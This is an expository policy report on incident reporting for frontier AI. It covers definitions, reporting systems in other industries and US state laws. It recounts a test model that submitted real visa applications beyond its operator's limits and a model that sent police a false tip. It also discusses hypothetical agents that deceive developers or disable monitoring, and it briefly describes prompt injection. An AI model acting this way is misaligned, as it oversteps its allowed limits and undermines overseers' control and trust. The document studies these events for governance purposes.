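# Adverse Event Reporting for Advanced AI Systems: Present Duties, Likely Future Rules and Internal Preparation

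## What is adverse event reporting for AI systems?

Adverse event reporting means telling an authority, in a set form and by a set deadline, that a product or system has caused harm, nearly caused harm, or behaved in an unforeseen and risky way. The term comes from medicine. The usual term in transport and workplace safety is "incident reporting", and writers on AI use both.

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an example from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. During a test, one of the company's models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It submitted 20 visa applications this way in May and August 2026, all of them incomplete. The department processed none of them and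 said its systems had stayed secure. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

The incident harmed no one and involved no hacker. Whether such a case is reportable, and as what type of event, depends on a few terms that authorities define differently.

### Hazard, near miss and incident

"Adverse event" is the broadest of these terms and covers any harm, malfunction or unexpected event that poses a risk. An incident is an event that meets a stated definition of harm or loss of control. Each law or guideline has its own definition, so the term is unclear unless the definition in use is specified. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. A hazard is a circumstance that could lead to harm.

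The visa case, with some invented variations, illustrates every stage. An agent (a model that can take actions by itself, such as browsing and submitting forms) starts a test with a live internet connection and instructions written for a practice site. This setup is a hazard even before the agent does anything. If the practice form failed, the agent opened the real one, and a network filter blocked the submission, that would be a near miss. In the actual case, the submissions went through and the agent crossed a limit its operator had set, which counts as an incident under US federal guidance even if no harm follows. If officials had then acted on a false application and cost a real traveler money, that harm would have made the case an incident under nearly every definition that covers ordinary harm.

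The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, classifies events mainly by whether harm has occurred. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) uses "AI incident" for actual harm and "AI hazard" for events and circumstances that could plausibly lead to harm, so near misses count as hazards. It also defines two more severe categories, serious incidents, such as a death, and disasters, which may exceed a community's capacity to cope. A series of small incidents can add up to a serious one under these definitions.

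Near misses matter because one weakness can produce many of them before it produces an accident. Hoefer notes that close calls can reveal what almost fails repeatedly, whereas an accident reveals a single failure. Aviation and other mature fields routinely record near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no comparable system for AI in wide use as of July 2026.

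### The parts of a reporting system

Reporting is narrower than the ongoing exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority about a qualifying event. Information sharing, by contrast, has no single trigger and runs in several directions.

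*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a 2025 Stanford University paper by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, lists the choices a reporting system's designer has to make: which events count, what a report contains, who files it and how soon, who receives and uses the information, and which penalties or protections apply. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also includes the policy goal, which affects many of the other choices. For example, an authority can promise confidentiality if it mainly wants to learn, but it may need names if it wants to hold companies to account.

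Gailmard and colleagues would require developers to report, because developers know most about how their systems behave, and would let users and other companies report voluntarily. There is some evidence that voluntary reporting is useful. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases.

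The trigger is the fact or belief that creates the duty to report, and it starts the reporting clock. Its wording can matter as much as the number of days allowed. In another of Anthropic's 2026 cases, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July; according to Hoefer, the company detected it in late September and the police heard of it in early October. A short clock that ran from the event would have expired before anyone at Anthropic knew there was something to report. A clock that runs from discovery avoids that absurdity, but gives a developer less reason to look. (California's clock is 15 days, or 24 hours where people are in imminent danger.)

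The OECD has proposed a common form for incident reports in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). The form has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, selected from 88 candidates in four existing schemes. The criteria include the date and a description of the event, the severity of the harm, the people affected, the economic sector and the type of model. The form suits a public register that takes reports from anyone. An investigator who wants to know why an agent left its test environment would also need the agent's instructions, its permissions and a log of each action.

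The receiver then has to act on the report. It can warn users, refer the case to an agency with authority over the sector, share an anonymized lesson with other developers, or revise its own rules. Penalties for not reporting encourage companies to report. A safe harbor, which is a rule that limits the legal penalty for events a company reports promptly and in good faith, also encourages reporting.

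### The case for reporting after release

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest official statement of the case for adverse event reporting. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, convened the group that wrote it in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. The report takes no position on particular legislation, but makes adverse event reporting one of its eight principles. Its argument is largely the same as that of Gailmard and colleagues, and the two groups share some members.

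Before release, a developer can test a model only for failures that someone has thought of, in settings that someone has built. After release, people use a general-purpose model for medicine, law, programming and much else, and companies train it further for their own products, which sometimes weakens its safety features. Some failures will appear only in these uses. A regulator who defines reportable events by their bad outcomes can learn of such failures without having predicted each one.

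The other reason for adverse event reporting is that companies hold most of the relevant information. Gailmard and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who warned publicly in 2023 of biological risks from advanced AI based on internal studies that outsiders could not read. A duty triggered by a concrete event gives a company less discretion over what to disclose than a periodic risk statement does. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) compares AI with social media, where platforms had no duty to monitor or report harms systematically and policymakers reacted only once there was a crisis.

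Reporting also costs companies less than licensing or regular audits, because they pay only when there is an incident to report. The reports might show that agencies already have the powers they need, or that a feared harm is rare. This makes the proposal attractive to people who disagree about how much to regulate AI.

All this assumes that whoever receives the reports can read them, investigate them and act. Bommasani and colleagues argue that reporting saves government resources because companies come to the agency. Yet they also want the agency to review submissions continuously, and note that handling mandatory cyber incident reports in the United States is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years. Gailmard and colleagues compare the US AI Safety Institute's $10 million budget for 2024 with a single $4 billion investment in Anthropic. An agency with a $10 million budget could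 easily leave many reports unread, which would undermine most of the case for reporting.

Both groups therefore advise starting with a narrow list of severe events. But reporting is meant to reveal failures nobody foresaw, and a narrow list will miss some of them. Gailmard and colleagues propose adding voluntary reports of lesser events and revising the list regularly. This is reasonable, though it again needs staff to notice what the voluntary reports have in common. Gailmard and colleagues also concede that a count of events is a poor measure of risk without figures on how much people use the AI system, and that nobody can report an event they fail to recognize. Events can go underreported even where reporting is mandatory, as Bommasani and colleagues observe of vaccine reactions.

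The visa applications also reveal a gap in the argument as proponents made it in 2025. They wrote about systems in public use, but the model that filed the applications was being tested. Outsiders usually see even less of a company's tests than of its products, so the point about who holds the information applies more strongly before release than after it.

### What the main definitions cover

The California and New York laws apply to frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is a company or person that has trained or begun training such a model. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. These developers must report "critical safety incidents". Sidhu and colleagues compare that term with its counterparts at the OECD and in the EU, and the federal guidance of October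 2026 adds another term.

| Term | Realized harm | Possible harm | Loss of control without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD: AI incident, AI hazard | Yes, as an incident | Yes, as a hazard | As a hazard, if harm could plausibly follow |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | Yes, if serious, or if it infringes fundamental-rights law | No | No |
| California and New York: critical safety incident | Yes, for death, bodily injury or catastrophe | Only where a model's deception raises catastrophic risk | Only in the same case of deception |
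| US federal guidance: control incident, near-miss | Not required | A near-miss is a risk of a control incident | Yes |

The OECD's list of harms is the broadest, covering injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The EU's AI Act uses a similar list but generally requires the harm to be serious.

California's law, SB 53, covers four situations. In the first, someone accesses a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorization, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. In the second, a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The state laws define such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of a listed kind will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In the third, a developer loses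 control of a model, and death or bodily injury results. In the fourth, which requires no injury, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception that a developer sets out to provoke in an evaluation does not count.

Under this wording, the theft of a frontier model's weights is not a critical safety incident if nobody is hurt. The visa applications probably aren't one either, since Hoefer's account contains no injury, catastrophe or deception of the developer. They would also not be a serious incident in the EU's sense, and under the OECD's terms they are at most a hazard. The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopted California's definition; an earlier version required 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

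The definition that fits is the federal one, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint document from the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). It uses "super intelligence", or SI, only because an executive order tells agencies to write that in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits an operator has set on the task, or the measures that keep it under human oversight, even if no outside party is affected. A control near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

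This wording helps catch problems early, but it doesn't specify how large an action must be to count as significant, and the agencies leave severity scores to future work. The vagueness does little harm in voluntary guidance, but a legal duty in the same words would leave developers unsure what to report and give enforcers a weak case.

### Source and target

The agencies separate control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system is the target. US federal law defines a cybersecurity incident, roughly, as an event that endangers information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates security rules. One event can be both types of incident, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to. But an agent may also cause a control incident without breaching any computer's security, for example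 by making an unauthorized payment, moving a machine it should leave alone or writing to strangers. A developer that monitors only for intrusions could miss all of these.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The term excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page or document and the model follows them as though they came from its user. NIST, NSA and CISA class those actions as instructed, along with actions caused by a backdoor deliberately planted in a model. Instructed and uninstructed actions have different causes and so need different remedies. The remedy for prompt injection is to keep attackers' text from steering the agent, but that would not help with an agent that submits real visa applications because a practice page is down, since nobody told it to.

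In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, the co-founder of a security company objects that the exclusion leaves a blind spot for affected organizations. The two cases can look identical to them. A hijacked agent that compromises a computer system still causes a cybersecurity incident, and other reporting rules may apply, which weakens the objection. But the problem remains in practice, because nobody may know on the first day of an investigation whether the agent read a hidden command. A developer who waits to find out before choosing a category will lose time under either one. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering further guidance, with one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

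### What public databases show

Public collections of AI incidents already exist. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses a machine-learning model to pick out cases from news reports. The AI Incident Database relies on public submissions and human review, and accepts alleged harms and near harms. The AIAAIC Repository includes events that "potentially" cause harm.

Such collections can show that a kind of failure happens, give test designers examples, and put some pressure on companies. They cannot be used to calculate how often failures happen, because they don't count the uses that went well, and a rise in entries may reflect more AI use, more press interest or more harm. Totals from different databases are hard to compare because the definitions differ. Sidhu and colleagues note that people in the field have not agreed whether a failure that recurs across many deployments is one incident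 or many. News reports also rarely include the logs and permissions that would explain a failure. Above all, the databases depend on someone outside the company finding out about the failure. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October 2026, five months after its model filed the first one.

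## What have reporting systems in other industries achieved?

Four US incident reporting systems all require companies to report the most serious events. The systems differ in how they collect information about less serious events and in the consequences a reporter risks. The table gives a simplified version of the rules.

| Industry | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers a report | Protection for the reporter |
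|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Airlines report accidents to federal authorities; anyone in aviation may report a safety problem to NASA | An accident, or a person's own judgment that something was unsafe | No fine or suspension for most unintentional violations reported to NASA within 10 days |
| Drugs and medical devices | Manufacturers, and hospitals for devices, report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA); clinicians and patients may do so | A serious, unexpected drug reaction (15 days); a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction involving a device (usually 30 days) | Liability shield for clinicians who report voluntarily |
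| Automated vehicles | Vehicle makers and operators report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | A crash within 30 seconds of the automation being in use, above a set severity | No immunity; companies can ask to keep some details confidential |
| Nuclear plants | Plant operators report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Listed events (one to eight hours by phone, 60 days in writing, as of 2025) | No immunity; some credit for problems a plant finds itself |

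### Aviation

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to the crash of TWA Flight 514 in December 1974. The crew misunderstood a clearance on the way into Dulles Airport, descended too early and hit a mountaintop. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning other airlines' pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, asked NASA to run such a channel because NASA has no power to punish pilots. The system opened in April 1976.

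Pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants can send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter with questions. They remove everything that identifies the reporter, send back the slip with the person's name as proof of filing, and destroy the original. If a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, though it cannot order a fix. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport staff agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could misread in bad weather.

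Reporters receive limited immunity. The FAA may still record a violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was the person's first in five years. The 10-day reporting period runs from the violation, or from when the person knew or should have known of it. Accidents go to the mandatory side of the system, where the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates causes but has no regulatory power.

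The NASA system received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. It has received more than 2.3 million reports in total, and NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts from them, or roughly one for every 280 reports. Most of the other reports are used for research or kept on file. The reports come mainly from pilots. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 of the 8,846 reports, and air traffic controllers filed 266.

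NASA says reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System helped develop crew resource management, which trains crews to share work and question one another, and contributed to a 1981 rule against nonessential activity in the cockpit at critical moments. NASA also gives the system some credit for the origins of the collision-warning equipment now in airliners.

### Drugs and medical devices

The FDA keeps separate public databases for drugs and devices. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* explains that a device report names the product and manufacturer, classifies the event as a malfunction, injury, death or "other", and includes a short description and the manufacturer's comments. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device makers file 90% of the reports in the FDA's central system because the law requires it.

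These reports have led to recalls and new warnings, but sometimes only after outsiders investigated. Gailmard and colleagues describe a partnership of academics and regulators, founded in 1998, that examined individual cases involving cancer drugs and blood thinners. It found reactions that neither clinical trials nor routine reports had revealed, and found them faster than the FDA did alone.

Most adverse drug reactions are never reported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 that compared reported reactions with those found by more thorough methods. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported. That figure covers mostly voluntary reporting across many countries and decades, so it is a poor guide to any one drug today. The best reporting rates in other industries are far higher. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial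 aircraft are reported. A bird strike is obvious and nobody's fault, whereas a doctor must first suspect that a drug caused the harm, often in a patient who was already ill.

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data too inconsistent to compare. Reports on medical devices that use AI have the same weaknesses and some new ones. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined FDA reports on AI devices authorized from 2010 through 2023, and its public dataset lists 823 such devices. Many fields in the reports were empty, and many of the entries were inaccurate, vague or misleading. The reports also contained nothing about the models' training or validation data. If a diagnostic model fails because its training data included too few patients of a certain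 kind, a report with no field for that data can record the wrong diagnosis but not its cause.

That study could measure how complete the reports were, but not how often AI devices hurt patients. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* says the same database cannot be used to find how common any type of event is, because an unknown share of events goes unreported.

Even finding the reports that involve AI is hard. A 2026 paper, *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, searched several regulators' databases and found no product codes specific to AI. The researchers had to screen reports by hand and sample the larger collections. They also tried automated language analysis, but it was not accurate enough. A regulator that wants to track AI failures should therefore include a field for AI on its form before it starts collecting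 reports.

### Automated vehicles and nuclear plants

In June 2021 NHTSA, the US road safety agency, issued a standing order that requires named companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Companies must report even fairly minor crashes of vehicles that drive themselves, but only more serious crashes involving driver assistance, where a human remains responsible. The order at first gave companies one day to report a serious crash, which Gailmard and colleagues cite as a model of near-real-time reporting. An amendment in June 2025 extended the deadline to five days and removed the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes whose only notable consequence was a tow.

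The order gave the agency grounds to act against a company that filed incomplete reports. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports left out the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty. A short deadline is reasonable when a company can correct its first report later, but that report still has to include the basic facts.

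Nuclear operators report in two stages. Under the rules as of 2025, an operator phones the regulator within one hour of declaring an emergency, or within four or eight hours of certain listed lesser events. The operator then files a written report within 60 days, usually made public, that gives the cause and the planned correction. This lets the regulator respond quickly while giving engineers time to find out what happened.

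Nuclear power had a case similar to the TWA crash. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The plant escaped serious damage, but operators elsewhere did not learn of the error. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same error, and part of the reactor core melted. The industry then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which circulates such lessons among plants. Wei and Heim note that the International Atomic Energy Agency runs three separate systems, for power plants, research reactors and fuel facilities. Regulators also rewrote the rules on training and control rooms in the same years, so the later safety record cannot be credited to reporting alone.

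In both industries, someone knew about the hazard before the accident and could have described it in a page. This is the best evidence for sharing near misses, stronger than any count of reports.

### Why raw counts mislead

Report counts, like entries in the public AI databases, rise with use and publicity as well as with harm. They also depend on how closely people watch a product and how willing they are to report. Reports to NASA fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, because the pandemic reduced air traffic, not because flying had become safer. By 2023 the count was back to 106,087.

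A new duty to report can raise the number of recorded incidents even if the danger hasn't increased. Dixon and Frase mention that crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot rose sharply between 2019 and 2023, to more than 736. NHTSA's reporting order took effect in the middle of that period, and the number of cars with the system was also growing. The total was reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to determine whether a mile driven with Autopilot became more dangerous.

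Calculating a rate requires a denominator, such as flights, miles or doses, and an estimate of how many events go unseen. The example below uses invented numbers for two AI developers that must report every case in which an agent goes beyond its instructions.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks run | 40 million | 10 million |
| Actual events | 200 | 200 |
| Share the developer detects | 90% | 30% |
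| Reports filed | 180 | 60 |
| Reports per million tasks | 4.5 | 6 |
| Actual events per million tasks | 5 | 20 |

By raw count, A looks three times as bad as B. Dividing by tasks puts them in the right order but makes them look nearly alike, although B's agents are four times as likely to misbehave as A's. Only the last row shows this difference, and a regulator cannot calculate it from the reports alone. If the regulator or the press ranks companies by reports filed, A will look worse because it monitors carefully, which gives it a reason to monitor less.

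People who run reporting programs know that fewer reports may not mean better safety, but they still sometimes read them that way. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counted 1,458 events and 2,079 reports in its program for charter operators. The foundation took the falling volume as an encouraging sign of better safety, but promised to check that crews had not merely tired of reporting. Its *ACSF ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) was more careful, saying that the data can show where risk is concentrated but not how much the risk has changed. Nobody investigates most of the reports in NASA's database, and the FAA similarly says analysts should not generally use them to work out trends, though they are very useful for spotting hazards.

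NASA once tried to measure the rate of safety events directly by surveying pilots about how many flights they had made and how many events they had seen. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) found that a substantial share of the answers were implausibly large and that many pilots had apparently rounded to numbers ending in 0 or 5, as General Aviation News (2009) reported. So even a survey designed to collect the denominator, in this case the number of flights, may not produce reliable rates.

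US health authorities use a better method to monitor vaccine safety. They have a system that anyone can report to, and they also use the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which draws on the medical records of large health organizations. From these records, researchers know how many people received a vaccine and how many of them fell ill afterward, so they can compare that rate with the rate expected without the vaccine. They can use the open system to identify possible problems, then use the records to test whether the vaccine is a likely cause.

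### Wei and Heim's nine case studies

Wei and Heim reviewed the literature on reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare, and sorted the systems by design. They found that a single system rarely works well both for learning from incidents and for punishing those responsible. A pilot who expects a fine will not volunteer a mistake, so industries that want both usually build two systems. Regulators tend to run the mandatory one, and an agency without enforcement powers often runs the voluntary one. Eight of the nine industries had more than the kind of independent database that AI mostly relies on.

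Most of the incidents people can learn from are near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. These ratios come from medicine, and nobody knows whether they are similar for AI.

Mandatory reporting can change behavior as well as inform regulators. When US states made companies report data breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite. Some of those laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also stolen the key. In states that ended the exemption for such cases, complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%. Carmakers similarly exploited vague wording when NHTSA asked for documents on safety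 defects. Some denied that a problem concerned safety, and one of them later recalled vehicles for that problem.

Reports also tend to go to companies rather than to the public authorities that want them. In a European poll on faulty consumer products, 81% of people with a complaint had gone to the retailer or service provider and only 10% to a public authority. For AI, the retailer's equivalent is the company that provides the app, which may have built it on another developer's model. A developer without a good channel for reports from these companies will miss much of what goes wrong. Dividing reporting among many authorities also causes problems. In the US, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 separate requirements for reporting cyber incidents.

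A well-designed reporting system can still fail, as one did in the rail industry. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation model closely and had NASA run the program, but only 23 of about 800 US railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Aviation's regulator, by contrast, had involved airlines and unions in the design from the start. Wei and Heim consider such industry backing essential, and the rail case supports their view.

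Wei and Heim chose industries that already had robust reporting, so they can say which designs seem to work better, but they have no comparable group of industries without reporting. They also did not weigh costs against benefits.

### Did reporting make flying safe?

Advocates of AI incident reporting often point to aviation, where accidents have become rare while traffic has grown. Gailmard and colleagues write that reporting by airlines and aircraft makers has helped reduce deaths. That is plausible, but the timing is weak evidence because jet engines became more reliable and flight simulators, weather forecasts and radar improved over the same decades. The crash of TWA 514, which killed everyone on board and led to NASA's reporting system, also led the FAA to require alarms that sound when an aircraft is about to fly into terrain. These alarms can prevent similar crashes whether or not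 anyone files a report.

The effects of reporting are also hard to separate from those of new technology. If reports helped bring about collision-warning equipment, then reporting deserves some of the credit given to the equipment. Researchers have no aviation industry with the same technology but no reporting to use as a comparison. NASA itself calls the number of accidents its system has prevented "unknowable".

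Reporting alone is not enough to prevent accidents. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. According to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), one voluntary program had received 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024, about 18 a year. Some reports in the various programs described problems that investigators later found, such as helicopters flying too high.

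Automatic position data showed far more close encounters. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and airplanes came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month, though much of that may have been ordinary traffic in crowded airspace. By a stricter measure, helicopters on two routes passed within 500 feet of an airplane 5.6 times a month, or about 67 times a year. That is still almost four times the number of reports in the voluntary program, although other programs also received some.

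The data did not lead to action. An FAA tool flagged 874 possible safety events in the area between June 2022 and May 2025, but the staff who reviewed them looked mainly for broken rules and classed none as a near midair collision. Tower staff had identified the collision site as a hotspot, but their proposed changes to the helicopter chart met resistance higher up. Most helicopter operators did not know they were setting off collision alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures as soon as it found out. The NTSB's finding of probable cause for the accident included the FAA's failure to review available data and act on recommendations.

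In aviation, reporting revealed hazards and sometimes helped fix them, but how much it contributed to the fall in accidents is unknown. Even with the most admired reporting system, the industry left a well-documented hazard uncorrected until it killed people.

### What may not carry over to AI

An investigator can test another aircraft part of the same design and usually expect it to behave in the same way. A language model may respond differently to the same request, and an agent's behavior also depends on the websites and tools it encounters, so a report that describes only what the agent did may not be enough to reproduce the failure. Wei and Heim also point out that such failures are harder to repair than most security flaws, because a developer cannot simply patch a tendency out of a model. However, developers that run models on their own servers can record every step, which few industries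 could do when they set up their reporting systems. Given what happened in Washington, developers should search these logs for patterns of failure rather than wait for people to file reports.

AI products also change faster. A warning about a badly painted taxiway stays useful until someone repaints it. By the time an authority has enough reports to see a pattern in one model, the developer may have replaced it, and the new model may lack that fault or have a different one. Lessons about the setup around a model, such as giving a test agent a live internet connection, will probably stay useful longer than lessons about the model itself.

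Because there are few frontier developers, a regulator can easily find them all and require each one to report, so it need not repeat the railroads' experience with volunteers. But the small number also makes anonymity harder to protect. Removing names protects pilots because there are so many of them. If only a few companies could have trained the model in a report, a description of its abilities and tools may be enough for competitors to guess which one did. Wei and Heim add that AI companies compete hard, have been reluctant to share technical details and have almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of aviation's voluntary programs. Close cooperation between regulator and industry made those programs work, but in AI it could leave the regulator too friendly with the companies it oversees.

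Causation is also often harder to establish. If an agent submits a real form during a test, investigators can use the logs to determine what happened. But when a person follows bad medical advice from a chatbot and becomes ill, the illness, the person's own decision, the company that built the app and the developer of the model may all have contributed. The FDA has faced this problem with drugs for decades, and its device reports cover suspected cases, without proof that the device was the cause. Requiring proof of cause in AI reports would make most of them arrive too late, while accepting any suspicion would mean that people had to sort through them.

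## What do US laws require developers to report?

Three states have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to report certain incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. As of December 5, 2026, no federal statute requires reports of AI incidents as such, and the federal guidance on control incidents is voluntary. However, two general federal cybersecurity rules can apply when an AI event also compromises a computer system. If a federal duty to report AI incidents is created, all three states can accept compliance with it in place of their own reporting rules.

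| Law | Status on December 5, 2026 | Who must report | Trigger | Clock | Receiver | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Frontier developers | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
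| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; in force January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers with models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Determination or reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services; 24-hour notice as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
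| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; reporting starts January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers | Reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | State emergency management agency and attorney general; 24-hour notice as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
| Federal securities rule | Took effect December 2023 | Public companies | The company's decision that a cybersecurity incident is material | Four business days | Securities and Exchange Commission, in a public filing | No fixed sum; the commission can seek fines |
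| Federal critical-infrastructure law (CIRCIA) | Enacted 2022; binding only once a final rule takes effect | Companies in critical sectors, as the rule defines them | Reasonable belief that a covered cyber incident has occurred, or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA | No fixed fine; subpoena, then court action |

### Which companies and models the state laws cover

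Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. Under New York's law, developers with more than $500 million in revenue have additional duties, such as publishing a frontier AI framework and sending the state summaries of internal risk assessments. The Paypers, a payments news site, incorrectly describes the law as applying only to companies above that figure.

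Businesses that only use, host or build applications on another company's model are not frontier developers (law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). They will often be the first to hear that something has gone wrong, but the state laws don't require them to tell the model's developer. A company that trains an existing model further should check more carefully whether it qualifies as a frontier developer, because the count of computing operations includes both the original training and any later training.

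The laws also cover incidents before release, including those in tests and in-house work, because a report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use. There may be a gap early in training, however. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model it intends to train with more than 10^26 operations, but the California and New York statutes define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that amount. Read literally, an incident halfway through a company's first such training run involves a frontier developer but not yet a frontier model.

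### What counts as a critical safety incident

New York and Illinois copied California's four types of critical safety incident almost word for word. Two of the four depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which has further conditions besides the thresholds for casualties and damage. Under the California statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

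- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm that the model did not materially contribute to. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage to property.

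**Stolen or altered weights.** A developer that discovers a theft does not have to report it under this provision until someone is hurt. Thieves will probably copy the weights quietly, and any injury will come later, from their use of the model. By then it may be hard to show that the stolen copy caused it.

**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The statutes cover "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", but it is unclear how large the harm must be. Suppose a model attacks a power company's network without human oversight. The attack could foreseeably have caused $2 billion in damage, but engineers stop it after $5 million. The event is arguably reportable because the catastrophic risk materialized and caused some harm. But the phrase could also mean that a catastrophic risk materializes only when the damage passes $1 billion or the casualties pass 50. A cautious developer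 would report the attack, since a law meant to give early warning would be of little use if it applied only after a catastrophe.

**Loss of control.** Developers must report a loss of control that injures even one person, and the injury need not be serious. The statutes do not define loss of control. If an agent ignores a command to stop and drives a robot arm into a worker, its operator has presumably lost control of it. It is debatable whether a developer has lost control of a chatbot that persuades a user to take a dangerous dose of medicine, because the developer did not want that outcome but could have shut the chatbot down at any time.

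**Deception of the developer.** This type of incident requires no injury. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, so deceiving a customer is not enough. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, though deception that turns up unexpectedly in a test of coding ability could still count. It must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that edits a log to hide a shortcut in a spreadsheet would probably not meet that condition, whereas one that disables monitoring while working on the company's security systems might. The developer makes this judgment first, so the state may never hear about a case the developer considers too minor.

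California's legislators chose this narrow scope to answer the bill's opponents. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), they limited some types of incident to cases that actually result in harm, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

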